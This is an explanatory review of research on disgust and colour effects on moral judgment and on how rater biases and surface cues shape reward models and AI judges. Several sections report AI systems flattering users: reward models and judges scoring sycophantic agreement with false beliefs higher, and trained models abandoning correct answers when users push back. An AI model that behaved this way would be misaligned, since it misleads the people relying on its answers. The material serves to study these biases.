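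The claim about awareness is harder to test, because researchers can explain any null result by saying that the disgust was too obvious, as they did after the gooey pilot. But Landy and Goodwin noted that a horrible drink, a very obvious source of disgust, had produced one of the largest effects in their collection.

The replication provides a partial test, because most of the laboratories asked people what they thought the study was about. Among those with no idea, the average rating was 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water, a significant difference. Among those who guessed at least part of the hypothesis, the bitter group judged less harshly than the water group (70.4 against 74.0), though not significantly. This pattern fits the 2015 reply. However, the unaware people who drank sweet punch, which they did not find disgusting, averaged 72.2, almost the same as the bitter group,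 so disgust can't be the whole explanation. People also guessed at the study's purpose after rating their drinks, which may have suggested the hypothesis to some of them.

In Brooklyn College's *A Matter of Taste*, Eskine describes a follow-up experiment in which people were told to set the taste aside and make a deliberate judgment. The taste made no difference to their judgments, except among conservatives. Landy and Goodwin list what appears to be the same experiment with 27 participants, which is far too few to show that the instruction removed an effect.

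As for bodily sensitivity, Ghelfi and colleagues cite a 2016 replication by Johnson and colleagues that looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

Other researchers have argued that disgust affects only purity violations, meaning acts people see as degrading the body or soul, such as incest or eating a pet. In an experiment by Seidel and Prinz (2013), the sound of someone vomiting made judgments of purity violations much harsher (d = 0.92) and had almost no effect on other offences (−0.06). Olatunji and colleagues found that people touching imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences. But when Landy and Goodwin pooled the evidence, the average effect was 0.10 for purity violations and 0.11 for other offences. In the bitter-drink replication, the stories about the cousins and the dog didn't show the predicted pattern either.

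Schnall's laboratory says on its University of Cambridge page, *Emotions and Morality*, that other researchers replicated and extended the original finding. Some did, but often only in part. Landy and Goodwin describe three experiments that each found the effect in only one group: people with poor control of their attention, people who have trouble telling their emotions apart, and people who scored low on mindfulness. Each result is plausible by itself, but researchers who test several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance, and here the effect appeared in a different subgroup each time.

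### Newer studies and a larger estimate

In the Japanese mindfulness experiment, Sato and Sugiura (2014) asked students to recall something disgusting. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) repeated that part online with 498 adults in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*. They calculated the original effect as d = 0.88, while their own effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 across four types of judgment. However, the people who recalled a disgusting experience reported no more disgust at the end than the others did, which weakens the result as evidence against the theory. The memory may not have disgusted them, or the feeling may have faded before the researchers asked about it. The result suggests that recalling something disgusting is an unreliable way to test the theory online.

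A recent meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, seems to contradict this result. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) pooled 101 studies with 18,180 people and found an average effect of 0.40, nearly four times the earlier estimate.

Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Forty of the studies measured how easily disgusted people are in general, and their average was 0.54. A study of this kind, *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues, 2019), examined whether people who are more easily disgusted also judge purity violations more harshly. Such a link doesn't show that a bad smell would change anyone's verdict. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people might notice other people's poor hygiene more, or that conservatism might make people both stricter and more easily disgusted.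 Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* argues more broadly that there is very little evidence that a lasting tendency to feel an emotion affects moral judgment in the same way as a passing episode of it.

The other 61 studies tried to change how people felt at the time, and their average was 0.30. That is still much higher than 0.11, but the review included only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it left out unpublished experiments like the ones that had averaged 0.03. It included the original bitter-drink experiment but not the replication with 1,137 people. It also counted political and religious attitudes as moral outcomes, along with verdicts on particular acts.

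The breakdown by type of disgust is more useful than the overall average. Dirty or polluted surroundings had an average effect of 0.05, and cleaning or reminders of cleanliness had an effect of 0.00. When both the disgust and the moral judgment were directed at other people, the effect was 0.68. When the disgust had no target, the effect was −0.03, across eight studies with 1,315 people. A bad smell in a rater's room would normally cause this last kind of disgust. The pattern fits the suspicion that disapproval of a person, not nausea, produced some of the larger effects in earlier experiments.

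### Disgust at the act itself

People can also feel disgust because of the act they are judging. Salvo and colleagues pooled 78 studies of whether moral violations cause disgust and found an average effect of 0.55. Part of this effect may come from word choice, since English speakers often say they are "disgusted" when they mean "angry".

This is different from cue sensitivity. If the owner in a story buries a dead dog instead of eating it, readers will feel less disgust, but the act has changed as well.

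Even disgust at the act is a poor guide to how wrong people think it is. In the first hypnosis experiment, people who read the stories without their trigger word rated the man who ate his dog 84 out of 100 for disgust and the shoplifter 20, but rated the two acts almost equally wrong, at 66 and 68. Landy and Goodwin also describe a 2011 study by Royzman and colleagues, in which a character had to commit incest to prevent serious harm to someone. People's beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance between their disgust and their sympathy did.

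## Colour: moral dilemmas on a black-and-white background

A foul smell might change someone's verdict by making them feel sick, but a checkerboard doesn't normally make anyone feel anything. Zarkadi and Schnall (2012), in *“Black and White” thinking*, therefore used one to test whether a cue could affect moral judgment without affecting emotion. They thought that a black-and-white pattern might encourage what English speakers call "black-and-white thinking". If so, it should make verdicts more extreme in both directions, whereas researchers in the earlier experiments had predicted that cleanliness would make verdicts milder and disgust would make them harsher.

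### Heinz and the checkerboard

The first experiment used a dilemma from Kohlberg's research on moral reasoning. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and he steals the drug that could save her because the pharmacist is charging more than he can afford. The participants, 111 visitors to a psychology website, rated the theft from 1 (right) to 7 (wrong). They read the story on a black-and-white checkered background, a plain grey one, or a blue-and-yellow checkered one. The blue-and-yellow pattern was there to test whether any strong contrast would have the same effect as black and white.

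Zarkadi and Schnall scored each answer by its distance from 4, the midpoint of the scale, so answers of 2 and 6 both scored 2. Suppose four people in one group answer 3, 3, 5 and 5, and four people in another answer 1, 2, 6 and 7. Both groups average 4, so they are equally severe. But the average distance from the midpoint is 1 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so the second group is more extreme.

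In the experiment, the average distance was 1.73 with the black-and-white background, 1.22 with grey and 1.14 with blue and yellow. Black and white differed significantly from both grey (about d = 0.54) and blue and yellow (about d = 0.64). Average severity hardly changed (3.51, 3.54 and 3.24). However, with only about 37 people per group, a difference had to reach roughly d = 0.46 to be significant, so these effect sizes may be overestimates.

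Distance from the midpoint also misses some changes. A person who would have answered 3 against a grey background but answers 5 against the checkerboard has switched from approving to disapproving, yet both answers are one point from the middle. Each person saw only one background, so the experiment could not detect switches like this.

If the effect were real, it would probably have little influence on a reward model trained on comparisons. A rater who privately scores two answers at 5 and 3 might move them to 6 and 2 after seeing the checkerboard, but would still prefer the same answer. The shift in scores would matter only if the developer also recorded how strongly the rater preferred that answer.

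In the second experiment, 130 online workers, paid 15 cents each, rated the morality of pornography, adultery, drug use, littering, smoking and swearing. The scale ran from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral), and the background was either the black-and-white checkerboard or plain grey. Ratings were on average 2.50 points from the midpoint with the checkerboard and 2.05 with grey (d = 0.48). They were further from the midpoint with the checkerboard for all six issues, but the difference was significant only for smoking, drug use and adultery.

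This was a weaker test of the idea. Most people disapproved of most of the issues, and on that side of the scale a more extreme judgment is also a harsher one. Zarkadi and Schnall therefore looked separately at the 39 people who had given at least one positive rating. Their positive ratings were slightly more extreme with the checkerboard (2.53 against 2.32), but the difference was far from significant. This experiment also had no blue-and-yellow group, so any strong visual contrast might have produced the same result.

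Zarkadi and Schnall suggested that their findings could matter in court, where even the colour of the floor tiles might influence a verdict.

### The replications

Vezirian, Sarda and colleagues (2025), in *"Black-and-White" thinking*, repeated the Heinz experiment with 8,602 French speakers and then with two English-speaking samples of 365 and 215 people. They found no effect of the background in any of the three studies.

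The French-speaking sample was large enough to detect a very small effect. If the researchers divided it equally among three backgrounds, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.07 between any two. The original differences were at least seven times as large.

French has a similar expression, and the English-speaking samples also showed no detectable effect, which weakens the objection that the effect depends on an English idiom. If those samples were also divided equally, one had about a 99 per cent chance of detecting the original difference between the black-and-white and grey backgrounds, and the other about 90 per cent. Both could easily have missed a d of 0.2, so a small effect limited to English speakers remains possible.

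A ceiling effect is also an unlikely explanation, because people disagree about Heinz and many answers should fall near the middle of the scale. Older people in the French-speaking sample judged Heinz more harshly, so the ratings could detect at least one other difference. Controlling for age and gender revealed no effect of the background.

An earlier draft, *Does background color affect moral judgment?*, describes a different plan. After a pilot study with 12,322 people found no effect, the researchers intended to run two preregistered replications, one in French and one in English. Each would have between 300 and 450 participants and use Bayesian sequential analysis, which means checking the evidence as the data come in and stopping early if it is clear enough.

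Such analyses usually use a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. A replication can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent.

The researchers wrote the draft before they had the final results, so its abstract contains both possible conclusions in brackets, including that this line of research is "a dead end". The published studies don't match the draft. Both smaller studies were in English, and one had only 215 people, fewer than the planned minimum, so it seems safer to treat them as ordinary replications than to assume they followed the original stopping rule. The French-speaking sample also has 3,720 fewer people than the pilot. It may be the same data after exclusions, but that is a guess.

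FORRT lists Vezirian and colleagues' paper as the only replication and records the replication as failed. It lists no replication of the experiment on social issues, so the evidence for that result still comes only from the original 130 people.

### Naming the colour of sin

People might still associate black with immorality, even if a checkerboard doesn't affect their verdicts. In *The Color of Sin*, Sherman and Clore (2009) tested this with a version of the Stroop task. In the classic version, people name the colour of a word's ink, and take longer when the word "red" is in blue ink. Sherman and Clore used words such as "greed" and "honesty" in black or white. People named the colour faster when immoral words were black and moral words were white.

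The first of their three studies reanalysed old data, according to Pacific Standard's *When Black and White Aren’t Black and White*. In 2004, Clore and two colleagues had found that people were quicker to recognise a word as negative when it was black and as positive when it was white. But when people had to name the colour instead, the word's meaning made no difference. Sherman and Clore looked at only the morality-related words in the colour-naming data and found an effect. As with Huang's subgroup of the Michigan students, the result needed new evidence to support it.

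In the second study, people did the colour-naming task before and after copying out a short story with an ethical or unethical ending. The unethical story strengthened the association in people who had shown little sign of it at first, and weakened it in those who had shown a strong one. Clore suggested that thinking about immorality had made people with a strong association aware of it, so that they could control it. He may be right, but his explanation, like the one for the gooey pilot, fits either result. The third study found the strongest association among people who rated cleaning products as especially desirable.

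Daniel's (2010) thesis at Tennessee State University, *Immorality-blackness associations and the moral-purity metaphor in African Americans*, was a partial replication. Daniel gave the colour-naming task to African American participants because most of Sherman and Clore's participants had been white. The same pattern appeared, and it was not significantly related to political orientation or gender.

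The broader link between black and bad has stronger evidence. Meier, Fetterman and Robinson (2015), in *Black and White as Valence Cues*, repeated one of the 2004 experiments with 980 people instead of the original 21. Participants sorted 100 words, such as "wise" and "foolish", into positive and negative as quickly as they could without making mistakes. They were again faster when negative words were black and positive words were white. The combined effect was clear but smaller, at about d = 0.27 compared with 0.46 in the original (here d is relative to how much the effect varied from person to person). However, this experiment measured how quickly people recognised a word's meaning, so it does not directly replicate Sherman and Clore's colour-naming result, and most of its words were not specifically about morality.

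The link may not depend on metaphor either. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that people respond faster when two things match on a simple dimension, and that word frequency contributes to such effects. Meier and colleagues think both matching and metaphor play a part.

A more recent experiment found no such effect with words about justice. In *Black–White Color Metaphors of Justice* (Xu, Sun and Zhang, 2026), 51 Chinese students sorted words as just or unjust. If people associate black with injustice, they should recognise unjust words more easily in black, but the students took an average of 928 milliseconds to sort them in black and 902 in white. Across all the words, they were about 10 milliseconds slower when the colour matched the supposed association (black for unjust, white for just) than when it didn't, but this difference was not significant. The sample was small, so the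 result is weak evidence against the association.

Xu and colleagues' second experiment did find a link between white and justice. Another 55 students, who knew no Russian, saw Chinese words, each with two possible Russian translations, one in black and one in white, and guessed which was correct. They chose the white translation for 58 per cent of the justice words and 43 per cent of the injustice words. Since the students had almost no information except colour, this shows that people will use the association when they have nothing better to guide them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the link also appears in automatic processing, but their sorting experiment doesn't support that.

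Researchers have also tested whether thinking about wrongdoing makes a room look darker. In *Does recalling moral behavior change the perception of brightness?*, Brandt, IJzerman and Blanken (2014) ran several replications and found effects that did not differ significantly from zero. Nine of their ten effects were significantly smaller than the originals. When they pooled the original and new results, the average effect on perceived brightness was d = 0.14, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.28.

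This failure is only weak evidence against an effect of colour on verdicts, because that effect would run in the opposite direction, from what people see to how they judge. As Brandt and colleagues explain, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that people understand abstract ideas through physical experience, but not the reverse. On that theory, darkness could affect a moral judgment even if remembering a misdeed never made a room look dark.

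### Why an association need not change a verdict

People are slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, but they don't come to believe the ink is red. Similarly, someone may take slightly longer to recognise "greed" as a negative word when it is white, yet still think greed is just as bad as before. Participants in the 980-person experiment sorted about 95 per cent of the words correctly. Colour slightly affected their accuracy as well as their speed, but pressing the wrong key in a hurry doesn't mean that someone has changed their opinion.

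Judging Heinz also takes longer and depends on more information. People have to weigh a theft against a life, which leaves time for a brief association to fade and gives them much better reasons for their verdict. Even if the association lasted, it might be too weak to change many answers. If a black background made everyone feel that the theft was 0.02 points more wrong, only about one person in fifty would give a different answer on a scale of whole numbers.

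The association also predicts something different from the checkerboard theory. If black makes an act seem worse and white makes it seem better, a pattern with equal amounts of both might have no effect, and there is no reason to expect it to strengthen approval and disapproval at the same time. Zarkadi and Schnall recognised this difference and said they were testing a mindset, not an association between a colour and a moral value. The successful replication by Meier and colleagues is therefore not evidence for the checkerboard result, nor does the failure of that result cast doubt on the association.

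Clore suggested in Pacific Standard that the association between black and immorality could help explain why American courts punish Black defendants more harshly than white ones. The colour-naming experiments can't establish this, because their participants didn't judge defendants. Testing it would require a study that varied the colour and measured the verdict.

A language model could learn from its training text that writers often use dark words for bad things, and still give the same verdict whether a story takes place in a dark room or a bright one. But a reward model's score isn't limited to whole numbers, so a shift of 0.02, too small to change most human ratings, could decide between two almost equal answers. A checkerboard can't directly affect a text-only model, though borders and brightness can affect one that judges images.

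## How a cue could pass from human raters into a reward model

Suppose a company's raters work in an office that smells of fish, and the smell makes them slightly harsher about wrongdoing. The reward model trained on their choices gives the same text the same score regardless of any smell in the room, so its cue sensitivity to real smells is zero. But if the smell shifted the raters' choices in one direction, the model may learn that shift as a permanent bias and apply it to every user's question.

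Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of influence "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the raters' feedback but is missing from the model's input. One of their examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week.

### When harshness cancels out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so equal harshness towards both answers cancels out, but that harshness still shifts absolute ratings. A model that learns to predict ratings by least squares, a standard fitting method, predicts the average over all the hidden contexts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove for unlimited data. The pooled disgust effect of d = 0.11 came to about two points on a 100-point scale, so the model's ratings would be about two points too harsh if every rater smelled the fish, and about 0.2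 points if one in ten did.

The same distinction appears in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which treats an AI judge as a rater with a certain severity. Its formula for pairwise comparisons includes terms for the order of the answers and for a judge's tendency to favour particular models, but none for severity.

The cancellation fails when the two answers take different sides. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to keep the money from a lost wallet, and one answer excuses the act while the other condemns it. A rater whom the cue has made harsher about keeping the money will probably like the excusing answer less, without disliking the other one more. Questions about right and wrong are therefore more exposed to the cue's influence than questions about spreadsheets.

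Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk allow for this by letting the shift vary with the type of prompt. In their model, raters in a normal state prefer one answer with probability p₀. Raters in the altered state prefer it with probability p₀ + δ, and they supply a fraction f of the labels. The average preference is then:

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove fδ, because fδ is a shift in the average. Moods that push different raters in different directions would mostly cancel out.

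Raters who share an office also make the shift harder to measure. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. Their labels give only about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, as are the paper's other values, and nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preference data.

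Comparisons offer some protection against a cue that strongly affects a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters' preferences depend on context hidden from the reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Say nine raters in clean rooms prefer the excusing answer by one point, and one rater in a foul room prefers the condemning answer by 20 points. The condemning answer has the higher average rating, by 1.1 points, but the excusing answer wins nine of the ten comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), later training shifts the language model towards answers with higher Borda scores. A weak cue can still change which answer wins if it affects many nearly undecided raters.

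### A worked example

Take the lost wallet again, and suppose that the whole disgust effect of d = 0.11 falls on the excusing answer. To turn this into a preference, we can use Thurstone's model, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes alongside Bradley-Terry. It assumes that raters' opinions of each answer follow a bell curve:

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((mean B − mean A) / √(SD A² + SD B²))

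Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.11, the result is Φ(0.11 / 1.41), or about 0.53. Without the smell it would be 0.50, so the smell changes about three choices in a hundred.

Suppose raters in a smelly room choose the condemning answer with probability 0.53, and other raters choose it with probability 0.50. If every label comes from a smelly room, a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the condemning answer ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12 points, higher than the alternative. If only one label in ten comes from a smelly room, the overall preference is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.503, and the difference is about 0.012 points.

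Training a language model on this reward can amplify the lead. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a shift in the reward difference multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by:

exp(reward shift / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller λ lets training follow the reward more closely. The values of λ below are only for illustration.

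| λ | Odds multiplied by, if all labels are affected | Odds multiplied by, if one label in ten is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 1.27 |

With λ = 0.1, a language model that would otherwise give the two answers equally often would condemn the act about 77 per cent of the time if the cue affected all the labels, and about 53 per cent of the time if it affected one in ten.

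The same training that amplifies this small bias also amplifies real differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a better answer's half-point lead multiplies its odds by about 150. The smell would therefore matter mainly when the answers were otherwise almost equally good.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The disgust effect is real, although the correction for publication bias put it at about zero.
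- A change in how wrong the act seems carries over in full to the rater's opinion of the excusing answer, and leaves the other answer alone.
- The two answers are otherwise evenly matched.
- Opinions of the two answers vary equally, follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other.
- The reward model fits the shifted preference exactly.
- Training the language model reaches the theoretical optimum.

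Most of these probably make the effect look larger than it would be, but two could make it look smaller. If raters who like one answer tend to like the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the preference rises to 0.54 and the lead to 0.18. If the smell also makes the condemning answer more appealing by the same amount, the original lead roughly doubles.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also use a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 as an illustration. They assume that stress affects 20 per cent of the labels and moves the preference by 0.15. Neither assumption comes from data, and the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

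### Labelling conditions that did change the data

No experiment has traced the effect of a smell in a rater's room through to a reward model, but researchers have run a similar study of screen layout. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, which had no bearing on whether a tweet was hateful. People labelled 26.8 per cent of the tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5 per cent when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech first and for offensive language afterwards.

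The researchers then trained a separate model on each layout's labels. The models' predictions differed, but less than the labels did. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about hate speech was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the labels and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the models. Each layout had only three labels per tweet, so some of the disagreement between labels was probably due to chance, which training tends to average out.

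The models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the other layouts. So the layout clearly changed the labels, but there is less evidence that each model learned the labelling patterns of its own layout. The labels were also yes-or-no, so general harshness doesn't cancel out as it can in a comparison.

A cue that pushed raters in random directions would still add noise to the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of noise by training reward models on about 160,000 pairs after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of them. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to swap about 16 per cent of the labels for a small model, and 33 per cent for a larger one, to halve the chosen answers' average lead over the rejected ones. In the worked example, the smell changes at most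 3 per cent of the labels.

But the damage depends on which labels change. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest leads, the models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30 per cent with the largest leads did much less damage. A weak cue would mostly change close decisions, where wrong labels do more harm.

Noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10 per cent swapped and 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. This suggests that a cue in the room could affect the model indirectly, by making the labels less informative so that the model relies more on a cue in the text, such as length. However, this would be hard to detect at the small effect sizes found for disgust.

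Asking raters to explain their choices probably wouldn't reveal the problem. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and were then asked to justify some of their choices. Four times, each person was shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

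The usual test of a reward model, which measures how well it predicts human choices kept out of training, has a similar weakness. If those choices come from the same raters under the same conditions, a model that has learned the raters' bias will score well, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out.

### Cues in the text being judged

The text a reward model scores can include a numbered list, a flattering phrase or a user's stated opinion, and the model can learn to reward these features if raters favour them. Adding or removing one then changes the score, so the model is sensitive to the cue itself, unlike the model trained on labels from the smelly office, which never received the smell as input.

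In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training strengthens a feature of this kind. They studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. A user's opinion isn't always an incidental cue, because the user may know something relevant, but a judge that rewards agreement with a false belief is rewarding a mistake.

In their analysis, the bias enters through comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Comparing two agreeing answers can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

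The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons, and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where the falsehood is dangerous. They choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

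When the language model is then trained under weak pressure, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose agreement adds 0.12 points to the reward, λ is 0.1 and the answers are otherwise equal. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 77 per cent of the time after training, while one that starts at 1 per cent will rise only to about 3 per cent.

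Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each of many questions that included such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

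They then tested the effect of selection by sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers amplified the effect of the reward's existing lean. The model became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreeing with the user, and less sycophantic on the majority, where the reward favoured correcting the user.

The raters' preference for agreement may come from favouring answers that seem supportive or from sharing the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this.

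They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.12 points. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a language model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A similar bias in a finished model may come from pretraining rather than preference labels. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families, from the pretrained stage to release. They put claims such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how much the probability of the suggested answer changed. Every pretrained model moved towards the suggested answer, and claims attributed to a professor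 had more effect than claims attributed to someone described as usually wrong.

Some of this effect occurred without a claim that B was correct. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no reason to choose B, but it still made the models more likely to answer B, with an effect at least half as large as that of a professor saying the answer was B. The sentence is close to a pure incidental cue, and the pretrained models responded to it without preference training.

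The tendency to give way in a conversation had a different origin. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, but all the later versions gave them up more often. This tendency didn't always begin with preference labels, because it was already present after the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage.

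Yao and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured their answers rather than any rewards they might assign. Their results are compatible with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, which concerns how training changes a model's starting tendencies. But they mean that finding a bias in a released model isn't enough to show that its raters caused it.

### What reward models keep from pretraining

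Reward models can also inherit broader leanings. The contrast between "Love" in Gemma-based reward models and "Freedom" in Llama-based ones was part of a wider pattern. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They compared how the models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", and words about individual achievement, such as "success". Gemma-based models favoured relationship words and Llama-based models favoured achievement words, with differences of about d = 0.40 to 0.43. These are differences in word rankings, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.11 for disgust.

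To find the source of the split, the researchers looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words. The split was already present in the pretrained versions, before any instruction or preference training. Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" than Gemma did in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

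In the researchers' own training runs, the gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model gradually gave higher scores to words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model to words such as "families". But two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team had used a method meant to preserve the base model's language abilities, and the method may also have preserved its leanings.

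An association between dirt and wrongdoing could survive in the same way. Few preference pairs are likely to differ only in whether the scene of a theft is clean or filthy, so training on the labels would do little to remove the association. This is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result. If it is right, a reward model could judge a theft more harshly because it happened in a filthy room, even though none of its raters did.

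Developers can also pass on a cue's influence by using a judge model in place of human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of Tülu 3, whose developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate some of the answers for preference training. If a filthy room in a story sways the judge model's ratings, the preference data will contain that bias, and the next model can learn it even if no human has the same bias.

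## Length, lists, brightness and borders: surface features that move AI judges

Researchers have measured how much list formatting, picture borders and other features of appearance affect AI judges' verdicts. Neither of the two main studies concerns moral verdicts. One tested judges of chat answers and compared them with people, and the other tested judges of how well a picture matches its description.

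### Five features of written answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions into counterfactual pairs. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions each contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

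Four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the answers. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the answers in each pair. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human verdict. For vagueness, the three were members of the research team, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They knew the study's purpose, so their verdicts deserve less trust.

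The study uses two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer altered to have more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in only the first two of four pairs, and people prefer it in only the last two. Both have a skew of 50 per cent, but the judge's miscalibration is 100 per cent, so a judge can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them about every pair.

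Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon less than half the time (47.5 per cent), but still much more often than people did (20.9 per cent). The judge models stood out on sycophancy, preferring the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people were split about evenly.

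Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so when little else differed, people slightly avoided these features and the reward model favoured them. An AI judge can therefore be sensitive to a cue that people ignore or dislike.

However, the human verdicts are an unreliable standard for some features. The paper measures agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Agreement was 86 per cent for vagueness, but only 72 per cent for length and 74 per cent for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would reach about 71 to 75 per cent, depending on how often they called a tie. People tended to prefer shorter answers overall, so their choices on length weren't random, but three different people could easily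 have reversed the majority on a given pair. Even an excellent judge would therefore disagree with many of these verdicts.

Some of the longer answers also contained more information. In the paper's example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one adds a daily duration of 30 minutes and mentions the hormone cortisol. A judge might prefer the long answer for these details.

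Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, separated these two explanations for judges that compare answers to questions about pictures. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate of agreement with people was 59 percentage points higher when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one. The gap was still about 45 points after the researchers made the answers equally long, so length explains only part of GPT-4o's preference for informative answers.

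Extra detail is a good reason to prefer an answer if the detail is true, but the judges often didn't check whether it was. In one example, a judge preferred an answer that named a park, even though the same model correctly answered, when asked directly, that the picture didn't reveal the name. Removing the pictures lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on that benchmark by only one percentage point.

### How a mild preference becomes a large skew

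Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models to find out where the preferences came from. When only one answer had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The trained reward models chose the list in 89.5 per cent of the rewritten pairs.

This rise could occur even if training didn't exaggerate the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5 per cent preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 points. If two answers were equal in every other way, a reward model that had learned exactly that lead would score the list higher every time, giving a skew of 100 per cent. Skew measures how often the list wins, not by how much, so it can make a mild preference look overwhelming. People are less consistent, so a group with the same mild preference would have a lower skew.

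In the controlled pairs, people chose the list about as often as the reward models did, so miscalibration for lists was low, at 12.6 per cent.

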